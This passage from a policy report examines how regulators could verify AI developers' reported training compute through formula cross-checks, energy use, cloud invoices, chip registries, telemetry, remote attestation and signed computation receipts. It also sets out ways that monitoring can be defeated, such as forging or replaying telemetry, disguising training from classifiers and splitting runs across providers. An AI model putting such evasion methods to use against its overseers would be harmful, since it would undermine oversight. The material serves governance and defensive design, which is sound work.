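The comparison would catch some gross errors. Suppose Kestrel has 5 trillion parameters in total and an engineer uses that number instead of the number of active parameters. The parameter estimate would rise to 1.2 × 10^27, more than twelve times the hardware estimate. But if the engineer wrote 4 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the gap would be almost exactly tenfold and might not trigger the warning that Erben and colleagues suggest.

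A slight understatement is much harder to catch. Suppose Kestrel's developer used 44 trillion tokens but left out the last 4 trillion because it regards that stage as "refinement", and that utilisation was 44%. The true total is about 1.05 × 10^26, so American law covers the model. The parameter and token counts in the filing give 9.6 × 10^25, while the hardware figures give 1.05 × 10^26, a gap of 10%. The gap between Meta's two estimates for Llama was nearly twice as large. The developer could also close the gap by reporting 40% utilisation, which is just as plausible as 44%.

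Near a threshold, a regulator could treat the higher of the two estimates as correct unless the developer shows, with a detailed calculation, that it is wrong. Kestrel's developer would then have to explain the hardware figure. An honest developer in the same position would have to do extra work, but only if it was within perhaps 20% of the threshold.

None of this helps if the developer falsifies both sets of inputs. Suppose Kestrel's training really took 80 trillion tokens and 200 days, or 1.9 × 10^26 operations. If the developer halves both numbers, the two estimates still agree perfectly. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing methods cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because every input comes from the developer. Very close agreement might justify further checks, since real records are messier. The regulator would need evidence from elsewhere to catch this developer, such as a cloud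 provider's bills or signed logs from the chips.

### Checking against energy use

The regulator can also estimate chip-hours from energy use. Erben and colleagues suggest using the energy figure that EU providers must already document. They say companies' wider environmental reports could also supply the data, if the figures are detailed enough.

The H100s that Meta used each have a rated power of 700 watts. At that power, 30.84 million chip-hours would take 21.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the chips alone. Servers, networking and cooling add to this, while a chip that is waiting for data draws less than its rated power. Suppose a developer reports 37 gigawatt-hours for a run, and the regulator estimates that each chip, with its share of the other equipment, draws between 1.0 and 1.4 kilowatts. The run would then have used between 26 and 37 million chip-hours, which at 41% utilisation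 is between 3.9 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This range is too wide to show whether a model is 4% below a threshold, but it could expose the falsified version of Kestrel. Doubling the length of a run roughly doubles its electricity use, so if the sustainability department had published the real consumption in an environmental report, the figure would be about twice what the compute filing implied. The comparison works only if the developer reports energy for each run, or at least for each cluster. A data centre's annual total also includes electricity for serving users and for other experiments, and a developer could blame the excess on those.

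### Inferring compute from performance

A regulator could also check the reported compute against how well the finished model performs. Larger training runs have generally produced better models, so Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator investigate further if a model does unusually well for its reported compute. This check is attractive because anyone with access to the model can test its performance, so the developer does not control the evidence.

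Training compute is most strongly related to pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Its relationship to average scores across many benchmarks is weaker, and Erben and colleagues say that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks.

In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP and that outsiders had typically overestimated their compute. Kaplan wrote that some of those models had advanced the frontier. In many cases, the company "used considerably less", according to the passage that backslashN quotes. The disclosure is a good test of the method, which treats leading performance from relatively little compute as suspicious. A regulator using the method would have opened an inquiry into Anthropic, but could not have determined from the test scores whether the company was under-reporting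 or training efficiently.

Kaplan credits better algorithms, and data from the same disclosure show why performance has become a poor guide to training compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. These comparisons are rough because Anthropic ran the capability tests under different settings for different models.

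Loss has also stopped following its old trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, November 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. On OpenAI's measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A regulator that applied the old relationship between loss and compute would infer a very large increase in the compute OpenAI used for its training runs. But better training methods could produce the same curve, and researchers have not agreed on an explanation.

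Nesov, commenting in the same LessWrong thread, guesses that methods introduced in 2026 are worth about three times as much compute. If so, a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP under the old methods now needs 10^26. A check calibrated on last year's models would overestimate that model's compute by a factor of three, and the most efficient developers would be the first to look as if they had underreported. The check would also miss a very large run if an inefficient developer got only a mediocre model from it.

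### How far to trust outside estimates

Most outside estimates of recent models use the same two formulas, with guesses in place of the missing inputs. Nesov's revised figures for Claude Opus 4 show how much the guesses matter. He first guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. He now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. When the number of tokens is derived from the number of parameters, an error in the parameter count affects both inputs. Here the parameter count fell by less than a third, but that alone cut the estimate by about half. Nesov had inferred the parameter count partly from the price of using the model and an assumed profit margin, which are both weak evidence about training.

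Estimates based on cost are no better. In March 2025 Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, in a correction that Willison (2025) reproduced. At $40 million, $4 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation in BF16, training would have taken about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. At $80 million, $2 per hour and 50% utilisation in FP8, it would have taken 1.4 × 10^26. Both figures fit the stated cost, but the second is thirteen times the first and exceeds the American threshold.

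A company's total spending is even less useful for checking a training-compute figure. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, this would cost $140 million, or less than 2% of the quarter's spending. Most of the money must have gone on other things, such as serving customers and running experiments, and doubling the size of the training run would hardly change the total. Epoch AI, where You works, warns in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that its estimates of leading developers' compute are more tentative than its standard data.

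Both of Anthropic's corrections went in the same direction, so outsiders may well systematically overestimate its models' training compute. But nobody outside the company has confirmed either correction. And once estimators adjust their methods to fit Anthropic's statement, as Nesov did, their estimates are no longer independent evidence about it. A regulator that wants to use performance as a check would therefore need a reference set of models whose compute it had verified in some other way. Even then, an outlier would justify only a request for records.

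### Which records to request

In the EU, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a provider. The records below cover both formulas. Most follow the lists in Erben and colleagues' study. The job list, step times, saved copies and approved budget are additions that would make it harder to adjust the inputs.

| Record | How the regulator can use it |
|---|---|
| List of training jobs, with the chips used and the start and end times | Add up chip-hours without relying on the developer's total |
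| Chip model and number format for each stage | Choose the right peak speed |
| Time taken by each training step, and telemetry (readings such as power and activity that the hardware records while it runs) | Recalculate utilisation |
| Model design, including total and active parameters | Check the parameter formula and decide whether it needs a more detailed one |
| Tokens processed in each stage, including repeats, and the length of the texts | Check the other half of the parameter formula |
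| Dated list of saved copies of the model, showing which copy each stage started from | Look for a missing stage, or an earlier run that the total leaves out |
| Budget and training plan approved before the run | Compare what the developer planned with what it reported |
| Energy use for each run | Estimate chip-hours separately |
| The developer's own formula for each stage | Find the step at which two estimates diverge |

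The plan is useful because engineers write it before anyone knows how close the final total will be to a threshold. Meta, for example, trained a series of small models to find the best design for a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. From the results, it predicted an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it eventually used. If Kestrel's developer had planned for 80 trillion tokens and then reported 40 trillion, it would have to explain why it stopped halfway, or forge the planning documents as well. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator when they commit chips to a run, usually a few days to two weeks before training starts. The regulator would then already have a copy of the plan.

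Complete logs would be unmanageable for the largest runs. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the number of chips in use, their utilisation and the total running time. Because averages are easier to invent than logs, a regulator could also demand the full logs for a few days that it picks at random after the run ends. A developer that had falsified its averages would then have to produce thousands of consistent records at short notice.

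## Comparing reports with the records of cloud providers, chip sellers and utilities

A developer can falsify its own logs much more easily than a cloud provider's invoices. Tax authorities have relied on third-party records of this kind for decades. Employers report the wages they pay and banks report the interest they pay, so a taxpayer who declares less is easy to catch.

The best evidence of how much third-party records help comes from a Danish tax experiment described by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The audited taxpayers had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, and about 40% of the income that only they reported. Because third parties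 report most Danish income, evasion came to only about 2% overall.

The next year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little left to correct.

The experiment randomized audits but not third-party reporting, and self-employment income may differ from wages in other ways. The auditors would also have struggled to find wages that an employer and a worker had agreed to hide. But differences in honesty alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

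Training compute is currently more like self-employment income, because developers count it themselves. But when a developer rents its chips, a cloud provider also records their use. The Danish tax authority sends taxpayers a return with the third-party figures already filled in. An AI regulator could similarly collect chip-hours from cloud providers and ask each developer to account for them.

### What a cloud provider already knows

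Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe in *Governing Through the Cloud* how cloud providers could check on AI developers for a regulator. They interviewed six providers, read the privacy policies of several more, and found that providers already hold most of the data needed for these checks.

| Record | What it contains | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, billing addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes, much of it |
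| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between machines | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Readings from each machine (only some providers collect these) | Activity of the chips and their memory | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code and training data | The job itself | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

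Billing records set an upper limit on the number of operations a training run on rented chips can have used. The provider can calculate this limit by multiplying the number of chips the customer rented by their peak speed and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues call this total the customer's compute budget.

In the hypothetical Kestrel case, the developer falsified its filing by halving the reported length of the training run, which brought the total down to 67 million H100-hours. If the developer had rented the chips, the cloud provider's invoices would show 134 million, and the regulator could use them to establish that half the hours were missing from the report.

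The developer could reply that it used the other 67 million hours to serve customers, and an invoice can't show whether that is true. An invoice also can't prove that even an honest developer stayed under a compute threshold, unless the developer rented very little. At peak speed in BF16, 67 million H100-hours would allow 2.4 × 10^26 operations, about two and a half times what Kestrel's developer reported. Cloud customers also pay for capacity that they reserve and leave idle.

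Few customers rent on this scale. Heim and colleagues estimate that passing 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the H100's listed BF16 speed, however, that would give 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so about 38,000 chips would be enough. With either number, a provider could use invoices alone to rule out nearly all its customers, and look at more sensitive data only for the rest.

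For those few, the provider can estimate how much of the budget the customer actually used. Counters on the chips record how many instructions they have executed, and the network layout shows which machines could have worked on the same job. Machines without a fast connection between them were probably not used together in an ordinary training run.

### Telling training from other work

To test the claim that Kestrel's missing hours were spent serving customers, the cloud provider has to classify the workload as training or serving. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the machines exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the outside internet. A service for users exchanges data with the outside internet constantly, and its load rises and falls with demand.

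Software can learn these differences. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished between AI jobs of ten designs with 95% accuracy, but they warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also note that researchers usually generate the test jobs themselves, and that real workloads would be more varied.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine standard readings from NVIDIA chips, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference (running a finished model) and other work. Their classifier recognized training with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training jobs, so a provider that ran 10,000 non-training jobs in a quarter would have to check roughly 300 false alarms.

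They also ran five rounds in which they tried to disguise training and then improved the classifier. The classifier averaged 95% accuracy on types of disguise it had not seen, excluding attacks designed with knowledge of earlier versions. Its accuracy on the hardest workloads was between 43% and 87%. The experiments used at most eight chips, so they are only indirect evidence about a run on 30,000. However, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the training that used several chips, which is encouraging for larger jobs.

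A classifier's result is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, but would be weak evidence in court. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask large customers to declare the purpose of each job and investigate when the readings do not match. If a customer declared a job as inference to its provider but described it differently to the regulator, there would be a written record of the contradiction.

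### Finding runs that nobody reported

Invoices help a regulator only if it knows whose to request. To find undeclared training runs, it needs a list of everyone who could have carried one out.

For rented chips, that list could come from identity checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud providers verify who their largest customers are, just as "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who is behind an account. This would include finding out who ultimately owns a company that rents thousands of chips. As of June 2026, American providers had no binding duty to verify customers or share that information with the government, according to the think tank CNAS (2026).

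Congress has mainly considered such checks as a way to enforce export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Remote Access Security Act would extend those controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. Under rules based on the act, cloud providers would have to verify their buyers and end users. That would help identify a restricted Chinese customer, but California could not use it to check whether an American developer had counted its chip-hours correctly.

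Records of chip sales also cover developers that own their hardware. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry in which sellers report each sale or transfer of advanced AI chips. Suppose the registry showed that a developer had bought 100,000 H100s, but the developer had declared clusters containing only 80,000. The other 20,000 could be in storage or have been resold. But they could also perform 10^26 operations in about five months at 40% utilisation, so the regulator would want to know where they were. Google designs its own chips, so the equivalent records would have to come from the companies that manufacture them.

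Electricity use is harder to hide, because a large data centre needs either its own generators or a grid connection that the utility has to plan for in advance. Satellite images also show the buildings and cooling equipment. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that grid monitoring and satellite images can reveal frontier-scale sites, but that small, scattered ones are much harder to find. A regulator can use these images to find a facility missing from a developer's list, but inspectors would have to determine whether the chips inside are being used to train a model or to answer users' questions.

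### Executive Order 14110 and Senator Warner's bills

The US government briefly collected two of the necessary lists, one of training runs and one of clusters. In Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make companies report the large models they were developing and the location and computing power of their large clusters. The department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed that September to make the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024).

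Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations, and of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast internal connections. The notice would also have had to cover plans for the next six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

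Officials could have compared the two lists and asked any company with a huge cluster and no declared run what it was using the chips for, but the cluster threshold was too high for this to work well. A cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second in BF16, or half as many in FP8. Kestrel's 28,000 chips would not have appeared on the cluster list, although they could pass 10^26 operations in under four months. A cluster of 100,000 at 40% utilisation would take 29 days.

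Both lists also came from the companies themselves. Heim and colleagues point out that the order did not say how anyone would verify the developers' reports. The order did require cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models above the threshold, which is closer to the Danish system, but it had no such requirement for American customers. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the quarterly rule.

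Senator Mark Warner's package of bills, introduced in July 2026, would require different information. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes two of the bills. The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would cover every data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it runs AI. Operators would report their electricity and water use, power contracts and backup generation each year, and two federal agencies would publish the figures. Penalties could reach $100,000 a day for a knowingly late or misleading report and $50,000 a day for a negligent one. The bill would also override confidentiality clauses that block the disclosures.

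The required disclosures do not include the number of chips, the computation they performed or the names of customers. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) presents the rules as a way to protect states and communities from data centres' demands on energy and water. Even so, 25 megawatts is a useful threshold for checking compute. That is enough power to run and cool roughly 18,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 160 days at 40% utilisation. The published list would therefore include most of the sites that could train a frontier model at a normal pace. The energy figures would reveal less, because a site's annual total does not separate training from other work.

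The second bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would create a public register of frontier models and give the National Security Agency access to each one at least 21 days before release. It defines a frontier model by what the model can do, so a developer could not stay off the register by undercounting its compute. But the duty to register applies when a company introduces a model into commerce, so a model used only internally would apparently not have to be registered. King & Spalding thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

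### Developers that own their data centres

Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no independent company bills them for chip-hours. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal cloud division, so that a developer could not avoid them by supplying its own compute. That would produce records, but the developer's own employees would keep them.

An outside power meter could partly fill the gap. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A day contains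 288 five-minute periods, so a site that did no training would set off about three false alarms a day unless the regulator combined the readings.

Over a full day, with a much stricter limit on false alarms, the method still caught at least 87% of runs using the best disguise the researchers found. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute. Nobody has tried the method on a real data centre with many chips, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger it. It detects only that training is happening, so it gives no total to compare with a report.

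The meter has to take at least two readings a second, but utilities typically record a large customer's use about every 15 minutes, so a regulator would have to install new meters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) separated training from other work with 97% accuracy using a much faster probe, but the probe has to sit beside the chip's power cable, which requires access to the building.

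### Providers with a stake in their customers

A cloud provider may not be independent of the developer that rents from it. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with such ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit when the developer advances quickly. They propose extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

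Colluding with a developer would be risky for a cloud provider, because a false invoice also misstates revenue, which the provider's financial auditors check. Someone would have to falsify the accounts as well. This safeguard is weaker when the provider invests in the developer and pays for its shares partly in computing credits, because less cash changes hands.

### Work split among providers

Suppose a developer rents 20 million H100-hours from each of four providers and runs the chips in BF16. No single provider's chips could have performed 10^26 operations, even at peak speed, but at 40% utilisation the four providers' chips together could have performed 1.1 × 10^26. The developer may not be trying to hide anything, since companies often use several providers to get enough chips.

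A regulator can detect a training run split among several providers by adding up their invoices, which requires all the providers to identify the customer in the same way and report to the same place. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that regulators could catch deliberate splitting under those conditions, because fewer than ten providers can support frontier training. They assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, so they would consider a regulator successful if it forces a hidden run to take three years or more.

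Their conclusion depends on information sharing that mostly does not exist yet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that detection will be difficult without it, and that newer methods make it easier to split training across sites because the sites need to exchange data less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a sceptical view that, if those methods keep improving, physical evidence of frontier training could become unreliable within a decade. Rahman recommends registering smaller clusters, tracking chips and examining companies' finances. For now, training at a single large site is much cheaper, and a developer that mainly wants to understate its total by 5% has easier ways to do it than splitting up its training.

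### Foreign sites and customer confidentiality

The largest cloud providers have data centres in many countries, and an American state has little power to demand records from a subsidiary in Norway or the Gulf. Even the federal government needed a new law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, after it had trouble obtaining data that American providers stored abroad. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the allied country where its customer is based, and that government would then pass on some of the information. They warn that if only one country imposes such duties, customers may move their work elsewhere.

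Customers will object to any scheme that lets a provider inspect their computing jobs. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing American providers to give the government access to encrypted user data would raise problems under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the First, which protects speech. Reporting chip-hour totals is much less intrusive than sharing code or training data. Heim and colleagues would limit reporting further, to cases where the provider has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

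That limit would protect customers but make routine comparison impossible. The Danish system works because employers report everyone's wages, not only those of suspected cheats. A legislature could instead require each large developer to authorize its providers to send the regulator one annual figure, the chip-hours it rented at all their sites, including those abroad. This would give the regulator a figure that did not come from the developer, without requiring providers to open any files.

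## What AI chips can record and sign about their own use

A developer that trains models in its own data centres has no cloud provider whose invoices a regulator could request. Its chips could supply evidence instead, but they currently supply much less than many policy proposals assume.

Those proposals often conflate telemetry (a chip's readings of its own power, temperature and activity), remote attestation (its signed statement about its identity and software) and compute metering. A compute meter would keep a count of the chip's operations that the owner could not alter, and sign the total. Data-centre chips already have telemetry, and recent ones also support remote attestation. As of April 2026, nobody had demonstrated a working meter of this kind, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms for governing AI through its hardware.

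### What telemetry reveals

The nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognize training come from a standard NVIDIA software library. They are power, temperature, memory use, how busy the processor and memory are, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the server. Collecting them does not slow the chip down, and they contain nothing about the model's parameters or training data.

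Training is recognizable partly because the backward pass makes it use about three times as much energy per token as running a finished model. A developer can spread that work out or mix it with other jobs, but cannot train the model without it.

The readings do not include a count of the operations in a training run. The reading called "GPU utilization" is especially easy to misread because it measures the share of time the chip was doing anything, not how close it came to its peak speed. A chip can show 100% utilization while performing 40% of the operations it could. An inspector who put a reading near 100% into the hardware formula for the hypothetical Kestrel model would get about two and a half times the total in its filing.

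The H100 also has more detailed counters for operations, instructions and traffic between chips. NVIDIA designed them for finding faults in programs, and reading them can be slow. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system that used NVIDIA's profiling tool to read detailed counters and made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

### Why the owner can forge the readings

Telemetry reaches a regulator through software on the owner's server. Whoever controls that server can return invented numbers, or record telemetry on a quiet day of serving customers and replay it during a training run. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the H100 keeps no sealed log, and that an owner with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

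A cloud provider can collect fairly trustworthy readings about a developer that rents its chips, because the developer usually controls only its own programs. A developer that owns its data centre controls everything, so Rahman and Tajdari say that their classifier would need three protections: a way to send the readings that the owner cannot interfere with, a signature made with a key in the hardware, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. The signature would also have to cover a fresh random number, so that the owner could not reuse old readings.

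Until chips have those protections, a regulator could use its own instruments. Rahman and Tajdari checked a desktop computer's power readings against those from an ordinary smart plug, and an inspector could check a server in a similar way. Gargiulo and Kulp intend the auditor to own their fast current probe.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a sensor around a chip's power supply to test whether the chip was doing only what its operator had declared. The detection software learned only from idle time and inference, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated training with inference, the software caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

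The sensor does not count operations. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if all 28,000 chips in Kestrel's cluster behaved the same way, the regulator would receive about 3,200 false alarms an hour. Sensors on a random sample of 100 chips would produce about 11 an hour.

Monfared and colleagues suggest a method that relies on neither the server nor the chip's own software. The regulator sends the chip a calculation based on a new random number and times the answer. If the chip is secretly busy with something else, the answer should arrive late. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indications of use rather than proof, and a late answer would not show what else the chip was doing. The tests also use electricity and interrupt paying work.

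### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation replaces the owner's word with a signature that the owner cannot forge without breaking the chip's security. The process has five steps.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It also records a "measurement", a short code that would change if anyone altered the firmware or its settings.
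3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip uses its key to sign a report containing the measurements and the random number. Last month's report would contain the wrong number, so the owner cannot send it again.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the certificate is still valid, and compares the measurements with the values the manufacturer expects.

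NVIDIA offers these checks in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and renters of its data-centre chips. According to NVIDIA, a program on each server collects the chip's signed measurements and sends them to NVIDIA's verification service. That service compares them with reference values produced with each firmware version and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

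A pass shows that the chip is genuine and in a known configuration, but not whether the chip was used, how many operations it performed, which model they were for, or what any other chip did.

If Kestrel's developer had trained for 200 days and reported 100, daily checks would show that the chips were still switched on during the other 100 days. That would justify asking what the chips were doing. The developer could answer that the chips were serving customers, and nothing in the signed reports would contradict that. The reports would also omit any chips the developer had never enrolled.

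Fleet Intelligence also collects telemetry, but according to NVIDIA, the chip signs only the integrity measurements. The program on the owner's server sends the telemetry separately.

### Trusted hardware enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor that keeps its data secret even from the machine's owner. Remote attestation lets an outsider confirm which program is running inside. If a regulator had approved a program that counted operations correctly, the regulator could rely on the program's signed total without seeing the developer's code. NVIDIA built an enclave into the H100, mainly so that cloud customers could protect their data.

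Researchers have used enclaves to test AI models. The enclave hides the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer, and both receive the score. Measuring a frontier training run is harder because the work is spread over thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes current enclaves as better suited to small tasks on a single chip, although NVIDIA has indicated that it will extend them to jobs that use several chips.

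### Receipts for computation

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which adds a second processor to record what the AI chip does. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the rest of the data centre, where it could inspect everything going in and out. A sealed enclosure would hold both processors and the chip's memory. If someone tried to open it, a separate circuit would erase the signing key.

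Each time the chip finished a piece of work, the guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to the result, recording how many operations had gone into it. The next chip to use that result would add its own work to the record. A verifier could follow the receipts from the finished model back to the random numbers training started from, and add up the operations.

At 40% of peak speed, each of Kestrel's chips would perform about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so the receipts for all 28,000 would total 9.6 × 10^25. The guarantee processors could then sign a single statement that training took fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact number. If the run had really lasted 200 days, the total would be 1.9 × 10^26 and the processors would not sign the statement.

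Adding up the work recorded on receipts is difficult because chips constantly exchange results during training. Suppose two chips each perform one unit of work and share it, so that each now holds a result that took two units. Each then performs one more unit, bringing its total to three, and they share again. Adding the totals on the two latest receipts would give six units, although the chips performed only four. Receipts therefore have to record which chip did what and when, so that the system counts each piece of work once.

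A developer could also leave computation out of the chain of receipts by generating synthetic text on other chips and loading it as an ordinary file. Petrie and colleagues recognize that developers could hide computation in supposed training data, and think the problem is probably solvable. One solution would be to require receipts for the text as well. Petrie and colleagues would also combine receipts from a whole data centre to show that no other large run took place there.

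Two other designs would provide less information or less security. One would place thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each using up a licensed allowance of computation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other would adapt the counters that chips already have. The survey describes this as the cheapest option and the weakest against cheating, and recommends it for domestic regulation where companies cooperate. The counters would help a regulator find honest mistakes, but a developer willing to forge its training logs might forge the counter readings too.

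### How soon chips could do this

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compute meters, receipts and enclaves for checking frontier training need research and development. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started now, the chips would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

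A second survey, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), covers ways to govern models while they are in use and seems more optimistic. It rates 15 of its 20 mechanisms as relying on technology that a major provider already has in commercial use. This rating means that the underlying technology exists, not that a regulator could depend on it. *Beyond Training* finds that the mechanisms are ready only if the company running the model cooperates, and that none is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

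Unlike a company checking its own systems, a regulator checking the company cannot assume that the company will cooperate. The ratings also depend partly on judgement. A second rater scored seven of Ansari's 20 mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

### Checking where chips are

Location checks are closer to widespread use because the US government wants to stop people smuggling chips to China. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge to a chip and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner cannot make a reply travel faster than light but can delay it, so a slow reply does not show that the chip is far away. The result is usually precise enough to identify a country. *Hardware-Level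 Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Timed replies would qualify, but so would periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that a smuggler could prepare for inspections that were not random.

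The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But NVIDIA, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed it.

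NVIDIA's location software, Fleet Intelligence, was originally optional, according to Wccftech. On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it to verify chips' location and identity. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service monitors more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large training cluster contains. It estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

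California would learn little about its own developers from either the bill or NVIDIA's new requirement. The bill covers chips that companies send abroad, and the requirement covers foreign cloud companies, so neither would apply to a developer with a data centre in Texas.

### Trusting the manufacturer

A regulator that uses remote attestation depends on the chip's manufacturer, which creates the keys and decides which firmware counts as good. Using another company's verifier only partly removes this dependence. Intel offers one for NVIDIA's chips, but says it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

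The problem is worse for Google, which designs its own AI chips. If Google's chips signed a report about a Google model, Google would in effect be vouching for itself. Petrie and colleagues propose that manufacturers publish the full design of the guarantee processor and let all the parties monitor how it is made. A regulator could then check the design, but would also need evidence that the factory had followed it.

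### Physical tampering and older chips

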